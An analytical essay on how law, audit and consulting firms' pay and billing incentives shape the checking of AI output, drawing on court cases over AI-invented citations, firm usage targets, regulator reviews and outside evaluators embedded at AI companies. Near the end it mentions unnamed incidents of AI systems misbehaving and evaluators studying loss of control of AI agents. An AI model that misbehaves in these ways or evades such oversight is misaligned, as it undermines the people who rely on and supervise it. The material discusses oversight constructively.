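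The firm's 2023 policy prohibited lawyers from charging clients for work product that AI had created. This rule protects clients, but it could also discourage lawyers with billing targets from recording that they used AI, which would make their work harder to supervise. Nothing suggests that this incentive influenced Preston.

The firm's management was slow to find out because its oversight depended on the lawyer who made the errors to report them. Opposing lawyers raised the errors on 21 August 2025, and five days later the judge encouraged Preston to speak to the firm's leaders. She didn't, and management learned of the problem only after the judge's order of 28 August, according to Gordon Rees (2025) in its response to the court.

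Gordon Rees then paid its opponents' legal fees of $55,721.20. At $200 an hour, that would have paid for nearly 280 hours of checking. A partner also searched about 2,700 documents that Preston had prepared and found one other affected filing, in a Georgia case. The firm's new policy requires every lawyer on a case to check the citations or confirm that a colleague has done so. The policy would have involved a second person in checking Preston's motion only if another lawyer had been working on the case.

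### When a manager or client relies on someone else's draft

A federal judge in a California employment case fined Lenden Webb, the managing partner of a small firm, $1,001 over a brief he hadn't helped to write. The judge also ordered him to take training in supervision and the ethical use of AI. A junior lawyer, whom the court had already sanctioned, had prepared the brief, which was filed in July 2025 with Webb's name on it. One citation combined a real case name with the number of a different case from another state. Webb admitted that he hadn't verified it, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Rules Senior Lawyers Liable for AI-related Errors by Junior Staff* (2026).

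The junior said she was using Westlaw's AI research tool for the first time and that something went wrong when she copied material into the brief. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, found no evidence that its tools produced the error. The judge couldn't determine the source of the error but was sure that nobody had read the cited case.

Even a small fine may matter if it is large enough to be reported to the bar. A Los Angeles judge fined another lawyer $999.99, one cent below the level at which the State Bar of California must be notified, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. Webb's fine was just above that figure, though it is unclear whether Webb's judge chose the amount for that reason.

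As the head of a small firm, Webb probably had more to lose from damage to its reputation than one partner among hundreds would. If so, ownership alone didn't make him check. But one false citation is weak evidence of how careful he usually was, and his pay isn't known.

Firms can also receive AI text from outside. Wilbur reports that in *Reddy v. Saroya*, Alberta's Court of Appeal held a lawyer responsible for false citations in a document that a contractor had drafted. The lawyer had banned AI tools at his own firm. A firm that bans AI therefore still needs to check citations.

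In 2025 Deloitte Australia delivered a review of automated welfare penalties to the federal employment department, under a contract worth about A$440,000. After the department published it, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected it, disclosed that it had used generative AI and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

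A contract with a set value paid in instalments looks more like a fixed fee than hourly billing. If the fee was fixed, every extra hour of checking would have reduced Deloitte's profit, as the second view predicts. But it is not known how many hours the firm budgeted for checking or how it paid the partner in charge.

### The same questions for each case

| Firm | Time pressure | Who approved or signed | Who found the error | Known cost |
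|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinsent Masons | Ten days for the first letter, about one for the second | Senior associate and partner, then senior associate alone | Judge | Clients' extra costs |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | Emergency motion | Partner took responsibility | Opposing firm | Not disclosed |
| Gordon Rees | Lawyer short of time | Senior counsel | Opposing parties and judge | $55,721 in opponents' fees |
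| Webb Law Group | Unknown | Managing partner named on junior's brief | Not reported | $1,001 fine for Webb |
| Deloitte Australia | Unknown | Unknown | Outside academic | Final instalment of the fee |

In all five cases, it is unknown how the firm paid its partners and whether it gave anyone credit for reviewing the work. Deloitte's is the only case with any clue to the type of fee.

Outsiders found the error in at least four of the cases. Errors that firms catch themselves never become public, so the public cases don't show that internal checks usually fail, and they are a poor guide to what careful firms do differently.

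Courts often penalise the lawyer but not the firm. The Alabama judge reprimanded Preston and revoked her permission to appear in his court, but he did not sanction Gordon Rees, because the firm had taken reasonable steps before and after the error. He did require the firm to give its lawyers his opinion and its updated policies and to confirm that they received them, according to ABA Journal. The firm had no record that Preston had acknowledged its AI policy.

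In *Johnson v. Dunn*, another Alabama case, the judge disciplined the lawyers but released their firm for similar reasons, as Gordon Rees pointed out in its response. A Delaware judge also fined a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger $2,500 but did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*.

If courts give firms credit for having a policy, partners have good reason to adopt one but less reason to pay for enforcing it. A policy doesn't fully protect a firm, though. Gordon Rees had already paid its opponents' fees in full. A court in Illinois ordered a firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that found their false citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

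### Deadlines, misplaced trust and poor training

Deadlines explain some of these failures better than others. Sullivan & Cromwell was seeking emergency relief, and Preston said she was short of time. In the Delaware case described earlier, the local lawyer the judge spared had received the filing at the last minute. But Pinsent Masons spent ten days on its first letter, and looking up one rule would have taken minutes. The judge in that case assumed that the firm's lawyers were under pressure at times, but still found no excuse for not checking.

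Deadlines and pay overlap as explanations, because a firm whose partners earn more by taking on more work may leave everyone less time for each matter. To test this, researchers would need the lawyers' workloads and time records, which aren't in the court papers.

Misplaced trust fits the Pinsent Masons case best. The judge thought the tool's replies read as though an intelligent person had written them, but the partner and senior associate said they didn't know the junior had used AI for the letter. They trusted a qualified colleague to have copied a rule from a reliable source, which would usually have been reasonable before AI. Because the junior hadn't mentioned the tool, they lacked a warning that might have led them to check.

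In the Law Society of Ireland's *Pinsents' botched AI use sparks dependency alarm* (2026), Edward Levey, a barrister who specialises in professional negligence, suggests that AI makes juniors more confident and less likely to ask for help. It also makes them seem more knowledgeable than they are, so their seniors supervise them less closely. This could happen under any pay system, but it might be worse where each partner supervises many juniors, because the partner has less chance to learn what each of them knows.

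Lack of training is a weaker explanation. The senior associate at Pinsent Masons said she hadn't heard of AI hallucinations, although the firm's policy described them, and Webb's junior was new to the tool. Better training might have helped both. But checks failed at Sullivan & Cromwell despite mandatory training on this risk, and at Pinsent Masons even though the tool repeatedly reminded the junior to check.

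In most of these cases the skipped check would have taken little time, which suggests that lawyers didn't skip it because they had decided it wasn't worth the effort. But courts mostly see invented citations, which are among the quickest errors to find. Reading a whole contract for a missing clause takes hours, so pay is more likely to affect whether someone does it. Pay therefore probably matters least in the cases that become public.

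### What the court database counts

Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, is the main public record of such cases. It covers decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It grew from 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026 to 2,184 on 10 October, an average of five a day.

The October figure comes from Vaquill, a legal data company that also analysed the 1,492 US entries. People representing themselves account for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found about the same split in June.

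Entries involving US lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. This seems to conflict with Charlotin's more recent remark that cases fell worldwide in 2026. Both could be true if the number peaked early in the year, or if the fall was mainly outside the US or among people without lawyers.

The penalties are usually small. Of the 587 entries for US lawyers, 158 include a payment of more than $1. The median of these payments is $3,000 and the largest is $110,204, including opponents' legal fees as well as fines. Professional sanctions are recorded in 116 entries.

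The database doesn't record the size of the law firm. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, looked it up for 114 US cases involving lawyers between June 2023 and early October 2025. Some cases involved several firms, so the table counts 129 firms and government offices. The figures come from Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*

| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
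| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26 to 100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 5.4% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

These counts predate the Sullivan & Cromwell case, and the share for large firms may have changed since. Pfefferkorn also had to guess whether some lawyers worked alone.

Pfefferkorn thinks AI tools must seem like a godsend to lawyers in small firms, who often have too much work and too little support. These lawyers may also have less access to reliable sources. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first high-profile US case involving citations made up by AI, the lawyers said their limited research subscription made it hard to find federal decisions. They used ChatGPT instead and cited at least six cases that didn't exist.

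The database doesn't give the number of AI-assisted filings that solo practitioners made, so their large share of its entries doesn't show that revenue-based pay leads to careless checking. Solo practitioners also bear their own losses. If sharing losses makes partners check less carefully, solo practitioners should check more carefully than partners in a large profit pool.

### Why the counts don't give an error rate

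The number of recorded cases depends on three things:

Cases = AI-assisted filings × share with a false citation × share that are caught and recorded

Suppose lockstep firms make 5,000 AI-assisted filings a year and 4% contain a false citation, while firms with revenue-based pay make 20,000 and 2% contain one. If courts catch and record one in ten of the faulty filings, the lockstep firms appear in 20 cases and the others in 40. The case count makes the lockstep firms look twice as careful, although their error rate is twice as high.

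The chance of getting caught also varies. Boies Schiller had the staff and the motive to check Sullivan & Cromwell's citations, but someone without a lawyer may not know how to check an opponent's. Other firms may notice a mistake and correct it before a judge comments on it. The database covers only court and tribunal decisions, so it leaves out almost all consulting reports, audit papers and private legal advice.

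Researchers could estimate a real error rate by drawing filings at random and checking every citation. US court filings are mostly public, and Charlotin has built an automated reference checker that could do much of the checking. Researchers would need about 1,140 filings from each group of firms to reliably detect a difference between error rates of 2% and 4%, and more if errors cluster within firms. They would also have to find out how each firm pays its partners and allow for other differences between the firms.

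That study would be much easier than planting errors in firms' drafts, but it would measure only mistakes that can be found by looking up a source, so it would miss omissions like the notice clause.

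## What firms now measure and reward

Firms that publicly reward their people for work with AI mostly reward them for using it or learning to use it. A few law firms have dismissed lawyers, or threatened to, over citations that AI invented. No large firm appears to have announced a bonus or promotion rule for checking AI output, though some may have unpublicised ones. Juniors who bill a client for checking already get ordinary credit for those hours, so the lack of a specific reward mainly affects checking that no client pays for.

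### A million prompts at Shoosmiths

In 2025 Shoosmiths, a UK law firm, offered its staff an extra £1 million if they together entered a million prompts into Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, during the new financial year. The firm tracked usage and planned to share the figures with staff every month, Law Gazette reported. Four prompts per person per working day would comfortably reach the target.

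Staff reached the target four months early, according to a later Law Gazette story, but would get the bonus only if the firm also met certain financial targets. About 1,300 employees had qualified for the previous year's bonus. If the same number shared this one, they averaged about five prompts per working day and stood to receive about £770 each.

Because the target was a number of prompts, a request to tidy up an email counted as much as a request to summarise a contract. Spending an hour comparing the summary with the contract didn't count towards the target, but asking Copilot whether its own summary was right did, even though that isn't verification.

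Individuals had little financial reason to pad the prompt count. Each prompt was worth £1 to the staff as a whole, so one person's share was less than a tenth of a penny. The monthly figures and the firm's obvious enthusiasm were probably stronger incentives.

Shoosmiths had already adopted Copilot across its operations in partnership with Microsoft. The firm says Copilot doesn't do work that needs legal expertise, because it isn't legally trained. Staff use it to check emails for clarity, and for summaries, analysis and research. This restriction limits the damage from unchecked output, but lawyers base their advice on summaries and research, so an omission could still affect the advice a client receives.

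### Log-ins at Accenture and reviews at KPMG

Accenture, a listed consulting company, has told associate directors and senior managers that they need "regular adoption" of AI to be promoted to leadership positions. In February 2026 it began collecting data on some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools, according to The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026). Staff in 12 European countries and those who work on US federal contracts are exempt. Two people familiar with the change called some of the tools "broken slop generators".

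A firm learns even less about how its managers use AI from counting log-ins than from counting prompts. A manager who logs in, finds the answer unreliable and does the work by hand gets the same credit as one who pastes the answer into a client's report. A manager who stops logging in after learning that the tool is bad looks worse than both.

Three executives at the Big Four accounting and consulting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) told the same reporters that senior managers and partners were harder to persuade to use AI than juniors were. The executives blamed discomfort with technology and attachment to established methods. They didn't mention lost fees, which is mild evidence against the view that partners resist AI to protect their income.

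KPMG planned to use its 2026 performance reviews to judge staff at every level on how well they had met its AI objectives, and already tracked their use of tools such as Copilot, according to Booth (2025) in *KPMG Staff to Be Rated on AI Usage in Yearly Performance Reviews*. Samantha Gloede, its global head of risk services, said the monitoring was "not for policing's sake" and would help KPMG measure what it gets from its investment.

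KPMG has also tried to identify skilled use of AI. It studied more than 30 features of how people use the tools and found four measurable signs of sophistication: how often people return to AI, how persistently they refine its output, how ambitious their first requests are, and how deliberately they choose a tool. Refining an answer is closer to careful work than logging in is, but a consultant can refine one repeatedly without checking it against a source.

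There is less evidence about consulting partners' own pay. McKinsey has been overhauling its pay system, which gives partners a base salary and a performance bonus. Craig McKellar, a recruiter quoted in City AM's *AI is driving McKinsey's business model and talent overhaul*, says the change reflects clients' growing preference for paying for outcomes instead of hours. The change could affect how much partners gain from using AI, but it doesn't reward them for using it.

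### What six audit firms didn't measure

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates UK auditors, asked the six largest audit firms how they approve and monitor automated tools, including some that use AI. Its *Thematic Review* (June 2025) found that all six tested tools before audit teams used them. Afterwards, they generally monitored only the more widely used tools, mainly to count how many teams used them, typically for licensing. One firm reported usage against targets, but none formally measured how the tools affected audit quality.

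The firms also had few ways to learn about problems with a tool already in use. They generally relied on the person responsible for each tool to notice when it needed retesting. Only one firm required every tool to be retested at least every three years. The FRC collected this evidence in 2024. Its review did not cover aids such as chatbots, which were the firms' only use of generative AI at the time.

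Emily Jefferis, KPMG UK's head of audit quality, replied that quantifying the tools' impact was a "subjective matter", according to a *Financial Times* story reposted in caalley's *Big accounting firms fail to track AI impact on audit quality* (2025). She said KPMG carefully monitored adoption and was close to its target of having every auditor use AI on every engagement. The FRC said firms had begun to modernise their oversight since the review started.

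Audit quality as a whole is hard to measure, as Jefferis says, but firms can measure narrower things, such as how often a tool's contract summaries leave out something important and whether that rate changes after a software update.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, published in March 2026, distinguishes three risks: the tool may produce bad output, auditors may misuse good output, and the firm's methods may rely on the tool in a way that breaches auditing standards. To reduce the risk of bad output, the FRC suggests careful design, testing before use, staff training and rules, and human review, but not changes to pay.

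Under the guidance, firms may review a tool's output less closely if the tool has performed well in tests. In one hypothetical example, AI summarises a company's board minutes, and the auditor still has to read the minutes. In another, AI picks out risky contracts for auditors to test, and by default nobody reviews how it classified each contract, so the firm relies heavily on having tested the tool. A partner paid on the profit from an audit has a reason to prefer the lighter review, so it matters who decides whether a tool has performed well enough.

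The FRC says that monitoring a tool's failures and its effect on audit quality "may provide valuable information", but doesn't require it. In *AI in audit* (2025), the FRC does offer firms a small reward for checking, since they may not need to document an AI research tool as fully if auditors check all its output against the cited sources.

The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that by July 2026 some firms were using generative AI to carry out audit procedures and write audit documentation, though inspectors had seen only limited use on the audits they examined. The FRC plans another review of how the largest firms govern and monitor generative AI. It also reports that some firms are trying to counter over-reliance on automated output by looking for curiosity when hiring and reinforcing it through training and performance management. Of the practices described here,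 this comes closest to rewarding people for doubting a tool, but the FRC doesn't say whether it affects anyone's pay.

### Credit for learning and dismissal for failure

Ropes & Gray, a Boston law firm, lets first-year associates spend about 400 hours, or 20% of their billable time, learning to use AI (Ropes & Gray, 2025). They can count time spent learning the firm's tools, evaluating new ones, writing prompts for client projects and experimenting, Law Gazette reports. The firm later gave full billable credit for a competition in which 25 teams of junior lawyers built AI tools for legal work. Elizabeth Reza, a partner on the firm's policy committee, said this put the work "on the same page" as everything else they did (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

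At the $600 an hour used in earlier examples, each associate's 400 hours would be worth $240,000 in fees. The true cost is probably much lower, because a firm can't sell all of a first-year associate's time. Even so, the firm credits a lot of work that no client pays for. Some of that work, such as evaluating new tools, is part of oversight, but the credit is for learning and doesn't cover checking client work.

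Other large US firms also track AI training. In Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026), firms with more than 500 lawyers reported that an average of 78% of their lawyers had completed it. Firms chose which questions to answer, so those with low figures may not have reported them. Most of the firms that used legal AI had a policy on it.

Firms generally impose penalties after a public failure. In February 2025 the personal injury firm Morgan & Morgan warned its more than 1,000 lawyers that filing made-up information could get them fired, according to KSL's *AI 'hallucinations' in court papers spell trouble for lawyers*. Bloomberg Law's *Cozen O'Connor Fires Associate Over AI-Generated Fake Case Cites* (2025) reports that in September of that year the firm fired an associate who had cited non-existent cases in a Nevada court. Such threats may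 make lawyers look up their citations, but they do little to make lawyers check whether a private memo has missed a clause.

ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that Butler Snow, the firm in *Johnson v. Dunn*, hired another law firm to review its case citations after its lawyers filed invented ones. That review came too late to make those lawyers more careful. If a firm commissioned an outside review of a random sample of its work every year, its lawyers would know in advance that someone might check their work.

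### Giving credit for review hours

A firm could extend Ropes & Gray's approach by crediting associates for hours spent checking AI output on fixed-fee matters. This would give associates time as well as money, which matters because the audit-quality bonus in the Dutch experiment had no effect on auditors who were short of time. A&O Shearman already sets a minimum share of billable hours for building AI tools, so a firm could presumably set one for checking their output.

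But crediting the associate doesn't help the partner, because the check still lowers the partner's profit on the matter. The firm could solve this by treating checking as overhead, so that all the partners share both its cost and the losses it prevents, as in one row of the earlier 50-partner example.

Partners could abuse this by recording ordinary work as checking. In a firm with 50 equal partners, one might get 20% of a matter's profit. By relabelling 30 hours of drafting that cost $200 an hour, that partner moves $6,000 of cost from the matter to the profit pool and earns $1,080 more. The firm would have to cap the hours recorded as checking or inspect some of the records.

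### Matching the fine to the damage

In *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proposed a pay scheme called OutcomeShare that combines a bonus for verified work with a fine for approving defective work. They developed it after studying what happens when firms reward employees for using more tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write.

In simulations, language models played the employees. When told to keep the AI working, they used an average of 21,100 tokens on a software repair, and 48.8% of the repairs succeeded. When told to get a correct result cheaply, they used 9,400 tokens and 48.2% succeeded. On hard repairs, however, the success rate was 39.8% under the first instruction and 25% under the second, partly because employees told to work cheaply sometimes accepted a faulty repair too soon. Rewarding employees for the number of prompts they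 send may therefore encourage wasted effort, although rewarding them for keeping AI use low may discourage useful checks.

The fine in OutcomeShare follows a simple rule:

*p* × *F* = *D*

If an audit catches a defect with probability *p* and the defect causes damage *D*, the fine *F* should be *D*/*p*. Someone who approves a defect then expects to lose as much as the damage it causes everyone else, and so chooses the amount of checking that is best overall.

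Suppose a partner bears the full cost of checking a memo, at $200 an hour, and a defect would cost the client $20,000. The firm audits one memo in ten after delivery and finds any defect in the memos it audits. The fine should therefore be $20,000 ÷ 0.1 = $200,000. The table compares this with a fine equal to the damage.

| Time spent checking | Cost of checking | Chance that a defect remains | Cost plus expected damage | Cost plus expected fine, at $200,000 | Cost plus expected fine, at $20,000 |
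|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 6% | $1,200 | $1,200 | $120 |
| Two hours | $400 | 2% | $800 | $800 | $440 |
| Six hours | $1,200 | 1% | $1,400 | $1,400 | $1,220 |

Two hours of checking is best overall, and the partner facing the $200,000 fine chooses it. With the $20,000 fine, the partner saves money by not checking at all.

A $200,000 fine would ruin most juniors and alarm most partners. The firm could lower the fine by auditing more memos, but that would cost more. If each audit takes five hours and costs $1,000, auditing one memo in ten costs an average of $100 per memo. Auditing four in ten would bring the fine down to $50,000 but cost $400 per memo, which is all that the two-hour check saves compared with no check.

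The right fine also depends on how the firm pays the partner. A partner who gets 20% of a matter's profit bears only 20% of the cost of checking, so a $200,000 fine would push that partner to spend six hours checking. The matching fine would be 20% of that, or $40,000. This extension isn't in the paper, but it suggests that one fine for the whole firm would work badly if partners bear different shares of the cost.

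Xu and colleagues' proof assumes that employees care only about average gains and losses, can pay the fine, and face a fixed chance of an audit. People usually dislike risk, so they might check too much or refuse the work, much as Dutch audit partners facing clawbacks turned away risky clients. The firm also has to know how much damage a defect would cause, which is hard to estimate for a missing clause that may never matter.

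In the simulation, the economical employees delivered 38.3 correct and 61.3 defective pieces of work a week without fines. Under OutcomeShare, they delivered 19.4 correct and 2.9 defective ones. The scheme therefore removed about 95% of the defects but also held back about half of the correct work. A law firm would have to redo the withheld work by hand, because its clients still need an answer.

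Xu and colleagues calculated these figures by applying a delivery rule to work the models had already produced, so nobody in the study paid a fine. When they instead told simulated employees about fines of different sizes, larger fines didn't consistently reduce defects. They say researchers still need to test the scheme on real people.

### Paying for errors caught

OutcomeShare's bonus depends on someone verifying the result. Software tests can verify code within minutes, but there is no equivalent test for a legal memo, and its faults may stay hidden for years. A firm that wants to pay for verified results therefore needs a substitute for such tests.

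A firm could plant known errors in AI drafts and pay reviewers for finding them. Suppose it gives each reviewer 20 planted errors a year and pays a bonus for catching at least 14. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors would earn the bonus about 91% of the time, and those who catch half would earn it about 6% of the time. The firm would find it much harder to tell the two groups apart using real errors, because it doesn't know how many of those the reviewers missed.

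A firm that tested reviewers by planting errors in a draft would have to remove any they missed before the draft reached a client. Reviewers might learn to look for the kinds of error the firm usually plants, such as a false citation, and neglect others. The test would still measure whether people find faults, unlike records of prompts, log-ins and training.

### What outside investors change

Private equity firms, which buy stakes in businesses and aim to sell them at a profit, are investing in accounting and law firms. Legal Futures reports that Zulon Begum discussed how this affects partners' pay at a webinar held by the Professional Practices Alliance, a group of advisers to professional firms. She said private equity investors tie pay more to financial targets than to traditional balanced scorecards, which also count other contributions. She expects lockstep, which bases pay on seniority,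 to erode further and pay to depend more on the revenue and profit each partner generates.

If she is right, outside investment could weaken the checking of AI work for the reasons behind the second view, and a scorecard that might have counted careful supervision would carry less weight. The investor may have a similar incentive to cut checking. If buyers value a firm at ten times its annual profit, cutting $500,000 a year from checking adds $5 million to the sale price, provided they don't notice any fall in quality.

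But an investor may pay for oversight that partners close to retirement won't fund, because it can recover the cost when it sells its stake. If better checking cuts the firm's yearly bill for claims and insurance by $500,000, the same multiple of ten adds $5 million to the firm's sale price. The investor's incentive therefore depends largely on whether mistakes come to light before it sells. Invented citations probably will, but missed contract clauses often won't.

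In its 2026 annual review, the FRC says outside money could pay for technology and specialists at audit firms, but that some deals may load firms with debt and make it harder for them to sustain audit quality. Ownership changes may also affect a firm's culture and ethics. Few deals have been completed, and the FRC describes the evidence as still developing, so there is little basis yet for saying which effect is larger.

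## What this predicts for safety norms

The three views predict different changes in how carefully firms check AI output, and events over the next few years could prove any of them wrong. If partners' pay matters most, a firm that replaces lockstep with revenue-based pay should check less on fixed-fee work, even if its clients and insurance stay the same. If liability matters most, checking should change with penalties and insurance terms, by about the same amount under every pay system. If firms check because they can bill clients for the hours, they should check less when clients stop paying for them.

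| What changes | If pay matters most | If liability matters most | If billing matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm drops lockstep for revenue-based pay | Less checking on fixed-fee work | No change | No change |
| Client stops paying for checking or moves to a fixed fee | Less checking, mainly where partners get a share of each matter's profit | No change | Less checking under every pay system |
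| Court toughens its rules on false citations | Little change | More checking of citations under every pay system | Little change |
| Insurer charges more to firms that can't show their checks | Little change if all partners share the premium | More checking under every pay system | Little change |

These predictions are inferences, and each assumes that a firm responds to only one pressure. Real firms probably respond to all three, so researchers who test them would mainly learn which pressure has the largest effect.

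### Telling the three views apart

A move to fixed fees can't by itself show whether pay or billing affects checking, because both explanations predict less of it. But if pay matters, checking should fall further at firms where partners get a share of each matter's profit than at lockstep firms. Suppose teams at both kinds of firm spend 15 hours checking a typical matter under hourly billing. After clients move to fixed fees, teams spend 12 hours at lockstep firms and 6 at profit-share firms. If the firms are otherwise similar, the loss of hourly billing accounts for three hours of the drop at profit-share firms, and the pay formula accounts for the other six. If checking fell to 6 hours at both kinds of firm, the pay formula would have made no difference.

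Better AI tools could also reduce checking, because firms would need less of it. Researchers could allow for this by tracking matters that stayed on hourly billing at the same firms.

The size of the profit pool is a less useful test of the pay view, because someone who favours that view could claim support from either result. German audit firms with small pools tended to do worse audits, which suggests that law firms with small pools would check AI output less. The free-riding argument implies the opposite, because a partner in a small pool bears a larger share of any loss.

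The Tenth Circuit's new certification rule, effective at the start of 2027, is a better test of whether liability leads firms to check AI's work. Suppose 3% of briefs in both that court and a similar appeals court contain a false citation in 2026, and the share falls to 1% in the Tenth Circuit and 2% in the other court in 2027. Better tools and greater awareness could explain a one-point fall in both courts, and the rule would then account for the Tenth Circuit's additional one-point fall. If liability determines whether firms check, the rule should have about the same effect at firms with different pay systems.

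Researchers should also look at work the rule doesn't cover, such as searching for cases that hurt the lawyer's own argument. If Holmström and Milgrom are right about competing tasks, lawyers may do less of that work once they have to certify their citations.

Insurance could provide a similar test. If a malpractice insurer started asking for error logs at renewal, firms that renew in January should start keeping logs before firms that renew in July. Researchers would still need to plant errors to find out whether reviewers caught more of them, since a firm can keep a log without reviewing the work more carefully.

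The best test of the billing view would compare matters that the same partner runs for clients who pay for checking and for clients who refuse. Many partners have both kinds of client. The partner's pay formula, training and habits are the same for both, so a large difference in how many planted errors are caught would point to billing. Clients who refuse to pay may send simpler work, so researchers would have to match the matters by difficulty.

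### Why firms check for conflicts of interest

Law firms already perform one safety check almost automatically. Before taking on a client, a firm searches its records to see whether the work would conflict with its duties to someone else. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules, one lawyer's conflict usually counts as the whole firm's, and lawyers should adopt reasonable procedures for finding conflicts.

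This check can make a partner lose a new client and the origination credit that comes with it. Large firms run it anyway, including those that pay partners for bringing in business, so revenue-based pay doesn't always prevent firms from adopting a safety norm.

Law firms probably check for conflicts of interest partly because an opponent or former client has a motive to find one and can ask a court to remove the firm from the case. It probably also helps that the search is quick and that staff who earn nothing from the matter can do it. Looking up citations in a court filing has the same advantages, but reading a contract for a clause that an AI tool missed has almost none.

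By analogy, citation checks will probably become routine whatever a firm's pay system, while careful reading of private work will probably remain uneven and depend more on pay and fees. This is an inference from the incentives. It would be wrong if, after several years of penalties, firms that pay partners based on revenue still filed more false citations than similar lockstep firms.

### Rules, buyers and imitation

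A firm that adopts careful checking on its own may lose work. In the earlier example, 15 hours of checking cost the firm $3,000 on a $60,000 fixed-fee matter. A firm that passes on the cost has to charge 5% more than a rival that skips the check, and the client can't easily see what the extra money buys. If every firm has to check, none of them faces this disadvantage. A professional rule can impose this requirement, and so can an insurer that covers many of the competing firms.

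Buyers can also start a norm before any rule exists. An opinion article on the website The State of AI argues that outside assurance began in other industries when buyers refused to take the seller's word. One of its examples is the Trust Services Criteria, which accountants use to report on how well a company protects data. The first firm to issue such a report had no accreditation, because nobody offered it yet. The article draws on cases where buyers got what they wanted, so it can't show how often such demands fail.

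Law firms' clients have so far pushed harder for discounts on work done with AI than for evidence that firms check it. Clients would do more to start a norm of checking if they asked how many errors reviewers had found in their matters, though they would have to avoid punishing firms for honest answers.

Firms also copy each other after a public failure, but they can copy only what they can see, such as a policy or training course. They mostly can't see how many hours a careful reviewer at another firm spends on a contract. So imitation may spread formal oversight faster than it spreads verification, which is roughly what has happened with outside evaluators at AI companies.

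### How OpenAI followed Anthropic

In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to the company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him citing the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, responded by promising the same.

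Anthropic's evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. Six METR employees now work with Anthropic's equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, including Apollo Research and Transluce, which test how AI models behave.

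| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six staff | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Four months for six staff, within an agreed scope |
| What the company can keep out of reports | Non-public information | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, and staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently |
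| What evaluators can say about the limits | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether they mattered | Which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected the conclusions | How redactions and refusals limited the conclusions |

OpenAI's version is more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. But the complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access.

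Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge but welcomes it because OpenAI acted voluntarily. Imitation therefore spread the practice within about two months, but in a weaker form.

### Publishing conclusions without the evidence

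The right to publish matters because evaluators have little other power. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that when METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up the veto under the October arrangement.

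For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and describe which evidence was missing, but readers have to trust METR's account of that evidence.

METR did publish a conclusion that Anthropic may not have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. One such disagreement shows that METR can contradict the company in public, but not how often it would.

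OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also give the company time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for a security flaw that others could exploit. But evaluators should record what they found before the fix, or the public may see only the repaired system.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR's funding avoids the most obvious conflict in auditing, where the company pays the firm that inspects its accounts. METR relies mainly on donations and does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. The companies do give it large amounts of free AI access. Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

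Accenture has a different arrangement, in which it tests Anthropic's models and safeguards and Anthropic funds the work directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the programme over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

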